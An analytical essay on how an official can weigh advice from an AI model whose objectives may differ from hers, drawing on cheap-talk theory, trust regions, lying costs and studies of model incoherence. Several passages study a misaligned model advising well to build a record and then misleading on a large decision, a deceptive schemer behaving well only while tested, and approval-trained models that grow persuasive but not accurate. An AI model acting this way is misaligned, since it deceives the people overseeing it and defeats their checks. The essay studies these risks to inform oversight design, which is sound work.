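*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* points out that an intermediary can reverse Dessein's ranking. In this example, the best mediator leaves an expected loss of *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is less than the *b*² under full delegation once the bias *b* exceeds 1/4. Delegation with a cap still does better than the mediator at every bias below 1/2.

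### When the bias may be large

Over a range of width *L*, delegating to the model is better than ignoring it if its bias is less than about 0.29*L*. The case for delegating is therefore strongest when the official knows least, but that is also when she is probably least able to judge the model's bias.

If the overseer is unsure of the adviser's bias *b*, her expected loss from delegating is the average of *b*², and a small chance of a large bias can account for most of it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the bias is 0.05 and a 10% chance that it is 1. The expected loss is then 0.102, which is worse than if she ignored the adviser, and the unlikely case accounts for 0.100 of it.

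Averages are also a poor guide to a decision nobody can reverse. An official who only takes advice can stop following it when she discovers that the model's objective is worse than she thought. If she has let the model sign a ten-year contract or put a security plan into operation, she may find out too late.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) studies a manager who doesn't know whether her interests conflict with her worker's. They agree about which of three projects is best in three possible states, and have opposite rankings in a fourth. Only the worker sees the state. With the paper's payoffs, the manager should let him choose freely if the chance of agreement is above 0.70. Between about 0.52 and 0.70, she should exclude the project he would pick in a conflict, and below 0.52 she should allow only the project she prefers in a conflict.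 In the paper's laboratory experiment, managers who delegated set tighter limits when conflict was more likely, but managers' choice between delegating and listening to the worker showed no clear trend.

They also note that Dessein's ranking can hold or reverse when the conflict depends on what the worker privately knows. The manager is then uncertain about both the size and direction of the worker's bias, and the worker's reports may become more informative.

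### Trust regions

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, replace the unknown bias with a single number. With probability α, the *alignment probability*, the adviser truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it is misaligned and may send any report at all. The overseer makes no assumption about what a misaligned adviser would send, so she judges each way of responding to reports by

$$\alpha\,E[\text{payoff if aligned}] + (1-\alpha)\,\min E[\text{payoff if misaligned}],$$

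where the minimum is over everything a misaligned adviser could do. Dworczak and Smolin don't assume that misaligned AI is actually malicious. The worst case stands for the overseer's inability to rule anything out.

They prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to a *trust region*, a set of reports that the overseer takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, she acts instead on the report inside it that would give her the smallest loss if the original report were true.

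For the official's fund, with all shares equally likely, their conditions give a lower limit of

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)(1+2\alpha)}-(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha}$$

when α is above 1/2, and an upper limit of 1 minus that.

| Alignment probability α | What she is willing to commit | Worst expected squared error | The same if she follows every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 only | 0.083 | 0.292 |
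| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.081 | 0.233 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.067 | 0.146 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.0050 | 0.0058 |

When α is 0.75, the overseer believes a report of 0.50 completely. A misaligned model that maximizes damage would never send that report, because it could take her further from the truth with one that led her to commit 0.36 or 0.64. Any report between the limits therefore comes from an aligned model.

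An aligned model sends a report of 0.36 or less when the right share is that low, and a misaligned model sends one when the right share is above 1/2. About a third of these low reports are false, and the right share behind the false ones averages 0.75. The right share averages 0.36 across all the low reports, so the overseer should commit 0.36 when she receives one. By the same reasoning, she should commit 0.64 when she receives a report of 0.64 or more. She doesn't need to bind herself to this rule in advance, because following it after each report is already her best response to the misaligned model's strategy.

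In Crawford and Sobel's model, divergence makes every report imprecise. With a known bias of 0.12, the official commits either 0.13 or 0.63. Here, moderate reports stay exact, but extreme ones lose all their detail. As α falls, the trusted range shrinks from both ends until only the official's prior estimate is left.

An overseer with evidence of her own can still reach extreme conclusions. In Dworczak and Smolin's example, a doctor decides whether to order more tests for a patient who is either sick or healthy. She has her own estimate of the chance that the patient is sick, and an AI reports another based on an X-ray. If testing a healthy patient is as bad as not testing a sick one, the limits are the same as in the table. Suppose α is 0.75, the AI reports 0.95 and her own estimate is 0.30. If she combined the two at face value, she would put the chance of sickness at 89% and order the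 tests. Her rule replaces 0.95 with 0.64, which lowers the combined chance to 43%, so she doesn't order them. If her own estimate had been 0.50, she would have.

If correctly identifying a sick patient matters more than correctly identifying a healthy one, the overseer's limits shift upwards, so she accepts higher reports than before and is more sceptical of low ones.

All this may be too cautious for an official who knows which way a misaligned model would lean. Suppose she is sure that it would push for as much money as possible. Low reports are then credible, and she needs only a cap on high ones, which works out at

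$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

When α is 0.75, the cap is 2/3, and her expected squared error is 0.037 instead of 0.067. Some information gets through however small α is. But if an official is wrong about the direction of the adviser's bias, the adviser can mislead her with the reports she has decided to believe.

### How likely must alignment be?

Suppose the official has to pick one of several drug candidates and knows that exactly one works. The model can identify the one that works and, if aligned, will name it.

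With two equally likely candidates, following the model gives her at least an α chance of being right, while a coin toss gives her 1/2. Advice therefore helps only if α is above 1/2. She can't benefit from doing the opposite of what a less trustworthy model recommends, because a misaligned model could name the right drug just often enough to make its reports worthless.

With *N* equally likely candidates, a guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*, so the model is worth following whenever α is above 1/*N*. If there are a hundred candidates, a model with a 2% chance of being aligned doubles the overseer's chance of picking the right one. The reports would be worthless if, counting both aligned and misaligned models, the right candidate were named no more often than any other, which is 1% of the time. A misaligned model can't bring the rate that low when α is 2%, because the aligned model alone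 keeps it at 2% or higher.

Dworczak and Smolin show that in general the threshold lies between 1/*N* and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows. Above it, advice is valuable in any decision where every piece of information is useful to the overseer. That condition excludes many practical decisions. If one of the hundred candidates were a poison that did ten times as much harm as the cure does good, a misaligned model would name the poison. An official would then do better to choose nothing, if that were allowed, than to follow a model with an α of 2%.

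If the decision is a yes or a no and the overseer has no evidence of her own, the threshold is never below 1/2, however many states there are. She should nearly always either follow the adviser completely or ignore it. Let *G* be what she would gain on average by saying yes only when yes is right, and *L* what she would lose by saying yes only when it is wrong, both compared with saying no. She should follow the adviser if

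$$\alpha > \frac{\max(L,G)}{L+G}.$$

Suppose programmes' merits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the official gains by approving those above 0.6. Then *G* is 0.08 and *L* is 0.18, so she should follow the model only if α is above 0.69. For a security plan where *L* is 99 times *G*, α would have to be above 0.99.

The weak point of these rules is that they assume α is known, though there is no agreed way to measure it for a real model. Overestimating α can lead to large errors. If the official sets her limits for an α of 0.90 when it is really 0.60, her expected squared error on the fund could reach 0.118, compared with 0.083 if she ignored the model.

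### What to let the model see

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, ask how much information to give a model that may be misaligned. Suppose a health service must decide which patients to give a risky treatment. It gains 1 for treating a patient who needs the treatment and loses 1 for treating one who doesn't. Its records show that 40% of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. It can let the model see another attribute, such as patients' heartbeat patterns, and ask how it relates to need.

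The model can't contradict the records, so its answer has to imply that 40% of all patients need treatment, but many false answers also imply this. Suppose the attribute splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and everyone in the smaller group needs treatment while nobody in the larger one does. A misaligned model can report that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two thirds of the larger group do. The total is still 40%, so the service doesn't detect the false report, and it treats the 60% of patients who don't need it.

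The service can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that singles out fewer patients. If the attribute singles out just under a fifth of them, the remaining group is more than four fifths of the population. Less than half of that group would need treatment even if it included every patient who does, so no report from the model could justify treating the whole group. The model can affect only the treatment of the smaller group.

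| Share of patients the attribute singles out | Payoff per patient, best case | Payoff per patient, worst case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The middle option is useful only where need is fairly evenly balanced. If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the model can never justify treating the larger group. Each additional patient it can single out then improves the best case by as much as it worsens the worst case. The service should therefore give the model a fully revealing attribute if alignment is more likely than not, and no attribute otherwise.

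The service can do better if it knows something about how informative an attribute could be. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. Under Fudenberg and Liang's formula, the best attribute flags about 16% of patients. A flag could be conclusive evidence that a patient needs treatment, but neither its presence nor its absence could lower the chance of need below about 16%. In the best case, all the flagged patients need treatment, and the service gains 0.163 per patient in the population. In the worst case, some of them still do, and it loses only 0.110. If attributes are chosen this way, consulting the model is worthwhile until the chance of misalignment reaches about 0.71.

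Whether the overseer should share her own evidence with the adviser is a separate question. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, where she knows how accurate the adviser is, she never should. The doctor's estimate protects her from a misaligned AI partly because the AI can't tailor its report to that estimate. Both kinds of secrecy fail if the AI can infer what it wasn't shown.

### Which decisions to hand over

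A misaligned adviser may also be much more accurate than the overseer, or have options that she lacks. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat alignment, accuracy and *reach* (the range of problems and options an agent has access to) as three separate things the principal may be uncertain about. They note that many people entrust their savings to an adviser even though they would rather not pay the adviser's fees.

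The conditions for delegating every decision differ sharply from those for delegating particular tasks. To delegate every decision in a rich enough class, the principal must expect that if she learned the agent's beliefs and objectives, she would agree with its preference between any two options. If she expects it to rank even one pair wrongly, the condition fails, because she might face a choice between exactly those two. The agent's superior accuracy can't make up for this, because in some decisions the facts are already clear and only the objectives differ.

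Particular tasks require much less. In one of their examples, a woman who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at some price *x*. Her agent will report a 60% or 40% chance of rain. She considers him badly underconfident, and believes it will certainly rain if he thinks 60% and certainly won't if he thinks 40%. If *x* is 0.90 and he thinks 60%, he will turn down a bet that she would want to take. She should still let him decide, because at prices between 0.40 and 0.60 he bets only when it is going to rain, and at all other prices he does what she would have done without him.

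An agent's reach, meaning the range of decision problems he can act on, can justify delegation even when he is no more accurate than the principal. Suppose a principal faces one of three boxes at random and can open it or leave it for a payoff of 0. The boxes are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, so she leaves the last and expects 0.67. Her agent has the same beliefs but faces one of five boxes at random, the same three plus two worth 2.5 and 5, so he expects 1.90. She would gain by delegating to him as long as he kept less than 1.23 for himself. Similarly, an AI model with greater reach than an official might find treatments that she could not. It might also have ways of manipulating people that she would never have used, and Herrmann and colleagues warn that greater reach can make delegation much worse.

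Their theorems assume that both sides have coherent beliefs and maximise expected utility, which may not be true of trained models. They treat their results as a benchmark and expect the problem to be harder with opaque systems.

### What a good record proves

The official could try to learn α from experience. Suppose an aligned model always gives good advice on small decisions, and let *h* be the probability that a misaligned model would have given equally good advice so far. After a perfect record, the alignment probability rises from α to

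$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)h}.$$

If a misaligned model would have spoiled one decision in four, the chance that it would have spoiled none in twenty is about 0.003. An official who started with an α of 0.75 should now be 99.9% sure that the model is aligned, and her trust region on the fund widens from 0.36–0.64 to 0.03–0.97. But a misaligned model that was waiting for a bigger decision would have given good advice all twenty times. In that case *h* is 1, and the record gives her no evidence about whether the model is aligned.

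*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies advisers whose motives are uncertain and who can show they are reliable only through their actions. An adviser benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that reputation. Suppose an official will ask a misaligned model about ten small programmes and then a large one. The model gains 1 from misleading her about a small programme and 50 from misleading her about the large one. If she stops listening after a single bad outcome, misleading her early would forfeit the chance to gain 50, so the model advises her well ten times and misleads her on the eleventh.

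She benefits from the ten good decisions. Sobel's theory uses this kind of incentive to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. But when she reaches the large programme, she should use the α she had at the start.

The overseer can reduce what a model could gain by misleading her if she divides the large programme into fifty parts and checks the outcome of each before starting the next. A model that misled her would then gain 1 before she stopped listening, whichever part it chose. Like funding in stages, this works only if the harm shows up before the last part.

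Another approach is to hide from the model which decision is the large one. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 proposal by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, in which the principal mixes real tasks with tests and the AI has imperfect recall, so it can't tell them apart. With enough tests, a misaligned AI either misbehaves in a test and is caught, or behaves well throughout, including on the real task. If there were 99 simulated programmes for every real one, the first programme on which the model misled the official would have only a 1% chance of being real. But the official has to construct 99 convincing simulations for a model that has far more expertise in drug programmes than she does. If it can recognise the real one, its good record on the simulations doesn't show that its advice on the real programme is honest.

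Judging models by their records can also make the aligned ones less informative. Suppose the official suspects that any model recommending the whole fund has a spending bias. An aligned model that gives weight to her future decisions may then report 0.65 for a programme that deserves 1, so that she will keep listening to it. This could produce better outcomes over many decisions, but the official would not learn that this programme was exceptional. Dworczak and Smolin rule out such misreporting by assuming that an aligned adviser always reports truthfully.

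## Can a trained model's objective be treated as a fixed bias?

Most of the results so far describe the adviser's objective with one number. A bias *b* of 0.12 means that the model's target is always 0.12 of the fund above the official's. For that to be true of a trained model, its target must stay the same when she repeats a question, and its bias must stay the same when she rewords the question or asks about another programme. The bias must not depend on how she or the developers treat the model, and in Crawford and Sobel's theory she must also know its size. The model's objective must cover only her decision, so that a false report carries no penalty in itself. Outsiders can often guess the interests of a seller or a general, but a model's objective comes out of training, and researchers disagree about how far any of these conditions holds.

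### Consistent errors and random ones

Suppose the right share is 0.40 and the official puts the same question to the model many times. The answers average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The mean squared error is 0.12² + 0.16², or 0.04. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of language models in this way:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

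*Error-incoherence* is their term for the variance's share of the total, which is 64% in this example. "Bias" here means the average error, whatever its cause, so a model that misread the same trial every time would be biased without favouring anything.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They answered questions on science (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU) and AI risk, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They also repaired software in SWE-bench, where automatic tests check the result. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the multiple-choice questions, bias measured how far the model's average answer was from the correct one, and variance measured how far individual answers were from that average.

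The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same, but errors were more random in the long attempts. SWE-bench attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less random. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small networks of increasing size learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, so the larger networks' remaining errors were mostly random.

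When the researchers averaged *E* answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* and the bias didn't change. They note that this is impractical for actions in the world, which often can't be undone. But an official who only wants a report can ask for it sixteen times and average the answers. In the example above, this would reduce the variance from 0.0256 to 0.0016 but leave the bias at 0.12.

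Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably be inconsistent, and less likely to come from steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large the variance or the bias is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent, yet it hardly ever errs. One commenter adds that a perfect player of a game that rewards randomising would also count as incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* explains the effect of reasoning length differently, suggesting that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can, which would be a property of the questions and not of the models.

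Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the paper, replied that the effect of length is extremely robust and the effect of size is mixed. He also apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post, which the team revised.

The experiments are only indirectly relevant to the official's problem, because exam questions give a model no incentive to slant its answers. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what developers intended. Where such a gap exists, they expect it to cause most of the error as models improve, because the other sources of error shrink. A model trained on user approval could therefore become less random and more biased as it becomes more capable.

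### What random error does to a report

Random error costs the official much less than a strategic bias of the same size. Suppose merit is normally distributed, in units that make her initial variance 1, and the model reports merit plus an independent normal error of variance *s*². Her best estimate is the report divided by 1 + *s*², and the residual variance is

$$1-\frac{1}{1+s^2}=\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

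If the error's variance equals that of merit, the report removes half of her uncertainty. If the error's variance is four times that of merit, the report removes 20%. The report becomes less useful as the error's variance grows, but it remains informative as long as that variance is finite.

The difference is larger for the official's fund, where a known bias of a quarter of the fund leaves all of her original variance, while independent error with a standard deviation of the same size would leave at most 43%. Repeating the question reduces the effect of independent error but not of bias. With *n* independent answers, the residual variance is *s*²/(*n* + *s*²), so ten answers leave 9% of the original variance when *s*² is 1.

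This calculation assumes that the error doesn't respond to her correction. A model that drew a new objective at random each time, and then pursued it skilfully, would exaggerate to undo the correction, so exact reports would again stop being credible. But if the random lean averages zero, the model can still credibly report whether its target is above or below average merit. If the lean varies as much as merit does, that report leaves 68% of her variance, whereas an equally variable error that didn't respond to her correction would leave 50%. Even a very unstable objective therefore leaves the adviser's reports informative, provided that it is as likely to lean one way as the other.

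### Does the model lean the same way in every situation?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". If a model's choices fit a single ranking, a *utility function* can represent them by giving each outcome a number. Larger models' choices fit a utility function better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues infer that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

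A good fit to one list of choices may not carry over to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They took 100 statements from the earlier list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A model should never become less likely to choose a statement as it improves, but across 16 model configurations, this held in only 59.5% of the comparisons on average. The models could tell which version was better, since they picked the better of two versions 97% of the time.

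Larger models didn't reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 41%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54%. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 sizes by 17 to 33 percentage points.

The test is strict, because a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. Most of the curves stayed close to a steadily rising line, so the results suggest an irregular lean rather than no lean. For the official, that would mean a bias plus noise.

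Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied a task closer to advice. Six models estimated numerically how much a person would value various flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function could faithfully reproduce any such set of judgments. These inconsistencies are in a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, so they would add error to its advice even if its own objective were stable.

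A model's stated preferences may also have no effect on its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings of outcomes, which predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work when asked.

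One result in the experiment suggests that a model's objective can affect its output. When winning would fund a harmful cause, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Developers had probably trained the models to oppose these causes. An official whose programme resembled one of them might get worse analysis without being told. But the study measured writing quality, and a model could write equally well for every programme while skewing a figure for one of them.

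A model's choice can depend more on a problem's wording than on its substance. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) gave nine frontier models three dilemmas, including a chemical leak where the instructions were to wait for legal review. It paraphrased each dilemma five ways without changing any morally relevant fact. At a given level of harm, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) presented one voting problem to 82 models in two logically equivalent forms. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time in one form and 68.8% in the other.

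In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can give varying answers without being incoherent, because the question may be ambiguous or the model may be indifferent between the answers and forced to pick one. They wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear right answers, sampled each model 20 times per question, and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. Frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues also report that larger models are more consistent on most conventional measures of consistency when these are applied to the *Hot Mess* data.

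Libert and colleagues designed their dilemmas to have two defensible answers, so indifference could explain some of those swings. An official's question about how much to give a drug programme probably falls between the two cases. The question is clear and important, but the evidence may support a wide range of figures, and a small change in wording could decide which figure in that range she gets.

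A principal can check whether an error comes from her wording by rewording the question. If she always used the same words, an error caused by them would look like a stable bias in the model. Suppose merit has a variance of 1, and the error in a report has a variance of 0.5 from the wording and 0.5 from chance. If she asks ten times in the same words, only the chance part averages out, and 35% of her original variance about merit remains. If she asks once in each of ten independent wordings, both parts average out, and 9% remains.

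Consistency is not evidence of honesty, because a model that always took the same position could have a bias of 0 or of 0.30.

### Learning the size of the bias

The official could estimate the bias from past decisions whose right answers are now known. Suppose the model's reports are 0.10 too high on average, and its individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.20. She would need 16 independent cases for the average error to be two standard errors from zero. This assumes that the model reported the same way in those cases as it will in the next one, and that she chose the cases without regard to how well the model had done.

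Asking the model about its own bias is less promising. Graham and colleagues asked such questions of a model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code. Most of its answers were misaligned in a generic way and only hinted at how it had changed. One described an assistant designed to write romance. Graham and colleagues found similar faults in other *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study misalignment. The insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities when asked "Who are you?" twenty times. Such models may be weak evidence about an adviser that steadily pursues one objective, and that adviser's answer about its bias would itself be cheap talk.

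### When lying has a cost

Cheap talk also assumes that the model's objective gives no weight to honesty. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a weight to Crawford and Sobel's model. If the report taken literally is *m*, the adviser loses

$$(a-\omega-b)^2+k(m-\omega)^2,$$

where *k* is the intensity of the lying cost. Small lies cost little, and each further step away from the truth costs more than the last.

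One might expect such an adviser to exaggerate less and so be more informative. It is more informative, but it still exaggerates almost everywhere. Suppose the official can infer the state exactly from the model's claim. Raising the claim slightly makes her commit more, which the model gains from at a rate proportional to *b*. It also enlarges the lie, at a cost proportional to *k* times the present exaggeration. Claims *m*(ω) at which the two balance satisfy

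$$m'(\omega)=\frac{b}{k\,\bigl(m(\omega)-\omega\bigr)}.$$

The claim is honest when the right share is 0, and the exaggeration then grows towards *b*/*k*.

With a bias of 0.30 and a *k* of 0.25, the model reports 0.53 when the right share is 0.10. The official expects the exaggeration and commits 0.10. The model gains nothing from exaggerating, but an honest report of 0.10 would leave it worse off, because she would take it for an exaggerated report about a nearly worthless programme and commit 0.004.

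The scheme fails near the top of the range because no claim can exceed 1. In this example, the model makes the highest claim whenever the right share is above 0.20, and she responds by committing 0.60. The lying cost therefore lets her tell bad programmes apart, but not good ones. The table shows how this changes with *k* at a bias of 0.30, where cheap talk would convey nothing.

| Lying cost *k* | Reports are exact for shares below | Residual variance | Share of original variance left |
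|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | none | 0.083 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.070 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.043 | 51% |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 6% |

In general, the report is informative as long as *b* is below *k* + 1/4, so a lying cost of *k* raises the limit on bias by *k*. The lying cost also changes Dessein's advice about delegation. Kartik's numerical results show that once *k* reaches 1/4, asking for a report is better than handing over the decision, whatever the bias.

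The model also connects cheap talk with verifiable evidence. When *k* is close to 0 and the bias is large, every adviser makes the highest claim and the overseer learns nothing. As *k* grows without limit, reports approach the full truth, the same result as when the adviser can withhold records but not forge them. Kartik shows that the equilibrium survives if the adviser may stay silent without penalty, because the overseer assumes the worst when the adviser is silent.

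### Penalties for lying and penalties for misleading

A correct figure can still mislead. Suppose the official's form asks for the response rate after twelve weeks, but a drug's merit also depends on how long the benefit lasts. A model that knows the benefit fades quickly would inform her better by reporting a figure below the true response rate.

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, give the adviser two costs for such cases. The *lying cost*, with weight *c*, grows with the distance between the report and the literally correct one. The *deception cost*, with weight *e*, grows with the distance between what the overseer comes to believe and what the adviser believes. The adviser also gains when the overseer's estimate rises. Bertomeu and Cheynel look for equilibria in which the report is a linear function of what the adviser knows, with no upper limit on claims.

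For the figures below, the adviser knows merit exactly. Merit has a variance of 1, and so does the gap between merit and the literally correct figure.

| Lying cost *c* | Deception cost *e* | Average exaggeration | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

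If the adviser is penalized only for lying, a heavier penalty reduces exaggeration, but the overseer learns nothing more because the adviser passes on all the imperfections of the form. A penalty for deception gives the adviser a reason to correct for those imperfections. When both penalties apply, raising the one for lying makes reports less informative, since it ties the adviser more closely to the literal figure.

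At a lying cost of 0.1, the reports are almost fully revealing but greatly inflated. As the lying cost shrinks towards zero, the information becomes perfect and the exaggeration grows without limit. At exactly zero, nothing ties the reported figures to the true ones, and the only linear equilibrium is babbling. Bertomeu and Cheynel note that an adviser would probably refuse such an arrangement. The lowest-cost way to get nearly full information is to combine a heavy deception cost with a moderate lying cost, as in the last row.

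Honesty training resembles a lying cost if graders mark down false statements and the model's objective comes to include avoiding them. It resembles a deception cost if they mark down reports that leave readers with wrong beliefs. Either way, graders have to recognise the fault, and when the model knows far more than they do, they will catch false arithmetic more often than a false judgement about which trial to trust. The lying cost might then be high on matters the official could check anyway and close to zero on the rest. At a bias of 0.30, if *k* were 1 on the first kind of question and 0.05 on the second, she would learn nearly everything from the model's reports on the first kind and nothing from its reports on the second.

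Training can reward persuasiveness instead of accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. A penalty for deception is harder still to train, because the grader would have to know what the model believed.

The theory also requires the penalty for lying to grow with the size of the lie and to apply to every report. If a model's habit of honesty lapsed when the wording was unfamiliar, the penalty would apply in only some conversations. An official who assumed that it always applied would then subtract the wrong amount from the model's reports.

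### Who sets the bias?

In Crawford and Sobel's game, the adviser's bias is fixed. But developers choose what a model learns from, and they can retrain it if they dislike the result. Mazeika and colleagues used what they call *utility control* to bring a model's preferences in line with those of a citizen assembly. This reduced the model's political biases, including in scenarios outside the training data.

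Retraining of this kind could matter more to the official than any change in how she reads reports. When the bias is small, residual variance is close to *b*/3, so halving the bias roughly halves the residual variance. Reducing the bias from 0.30 to 0.20 would turn a useless report into one that removes 27% of her variance. It may therefore make sense to compare an elaborate questioning scheme with the cost of training a better model.

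Developers have interests of their own, however. One that also sold the model to drug companies might prefer it to lean towards spending, and the bias the official faced would then reflect the developer's interests. The official can also help to create the bias she later has to correct for, if she rates reports highly when they support what she already planned and the developer trains on her ratings.

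### Reasons to expect a stable bias anyway

A system can acquire a wrong objective that nobody chose and pursue it consistently. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions another agent that was trained to open chests with keys and also developed the goal of collecting keys. An adviser could likewise learn to favour large trials if the best programmes in its training data also had the largest trials, and nobody would notice until it assessed a large trial of a useless drug.

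*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* discusses why sceptics doubt that goals like these would lead an AI system to disempower humanity. That outcome would require misalignment in a much stronger sense than the cheap-talk problem does, since even a modest bias towards spending rules out exact reports.

Developers are also working to make models pursue long tasks reliably, which RobertM argues amounts to building coherent optimisers. Sohl-Dickstein replies that developers are reducing total error, with no comparable pressure on how the remaining error divides between bias and variance. Neither argument establishes what a superhuman model's objective would look like. The evidence on preferences comes from models that are not superhuman advisers, and reasoning already makes the preferences of some of these models more consistent.

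RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about a *deceptive schemer*, a model that behaves well during training and testing but later follows another objective. Sohl-Dickstein expects such a model's errors to be measured as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM replies to another commenter that it could look incoherent but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. The two positions are compatible if they refer to measurements taken at different times. A schemer's bias would be plain in data from the decisions it was waiting for. In tests it would make only honest mistakes, so all of its measured error could be random whatever its real bias was. Retraining might not help either, since developers would be correcting behaviour that was already good.

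The period that matters to the official may be a single afternoon. Developers may retrain the model next month, but that doesn't change the version that wrote her report. If that version favours spending whenever the question concerns a drug programme, she faces the fixed bias described in the theory, however its objective arose and however soon somebody will revise it. Revision can also make what she has learned out of date. If she has used sixteen decisions to establish that one version adds 0.10, she has to estimate the bias again when the next version arrives.

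## What do reports become when they are learned from reward?

Retraining affects how a model chooses its reports as well as the size of its bias. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, the adviser works out how the official will read each possible report and sends the one that best serves its own objective. A trained model may never reason this way and may send a report only because similar reports earned high rewards in training. Learning this way need not lead to an equilibrium.

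Working out a good equilibrium may also be too hard. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that when there are many states and many possible decisions, finding the adviser's best equilibrium, even approximately, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem quickly as the problems grow. It is also NP-hard to tell whether any equilibrium would leave the overseer better off than babbling. These are worst-case results, and fast methods exist when the overseer only has to answer yes or no. But for a complicated decision, even a superhuman adviser might have to learn by trial and error which reports work.

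### An adviser that keeps a table

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, put a simple learning algorithm in the adviser's place. The method, *Q-learning*, keeps a table of how well each report has worked in each state. Suppose the right share of the fund can be 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, which makes 21 values, and that there are also 21 possible reports. In each round:

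1. The algorithm observes the right share.
2. It picks a report at random, with much better odds for reports that have high entries for that share. Occasionally it ignores the table and picks any report with equal probability.
3. The official reads the report and commits money. The algorithm's reward is minus the squared distance between her decision and its target.
4. The algorithm moves the entry for that share and that report a small step towards the reward, and leaves every other entry alone.

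If *Q*(ω, *m*) is the entry for report *m* when the right share is ω, the last step is

$$Q_{\text{new}}(\omega,m)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(\omega,m)+\alpha\times\text{reward},$$

where α, the learning rate, is 0.05 in their simulations. Suppose the bias is 0.10, the right share is 0.40, and the algorithm sends report "K". If the official commits 0.50, the reward is 0, the highest possible. An entry of −0.04 rises to −0.038, and the algorithm becomes slightly more likely to send "K" the next time the share is 0.40.

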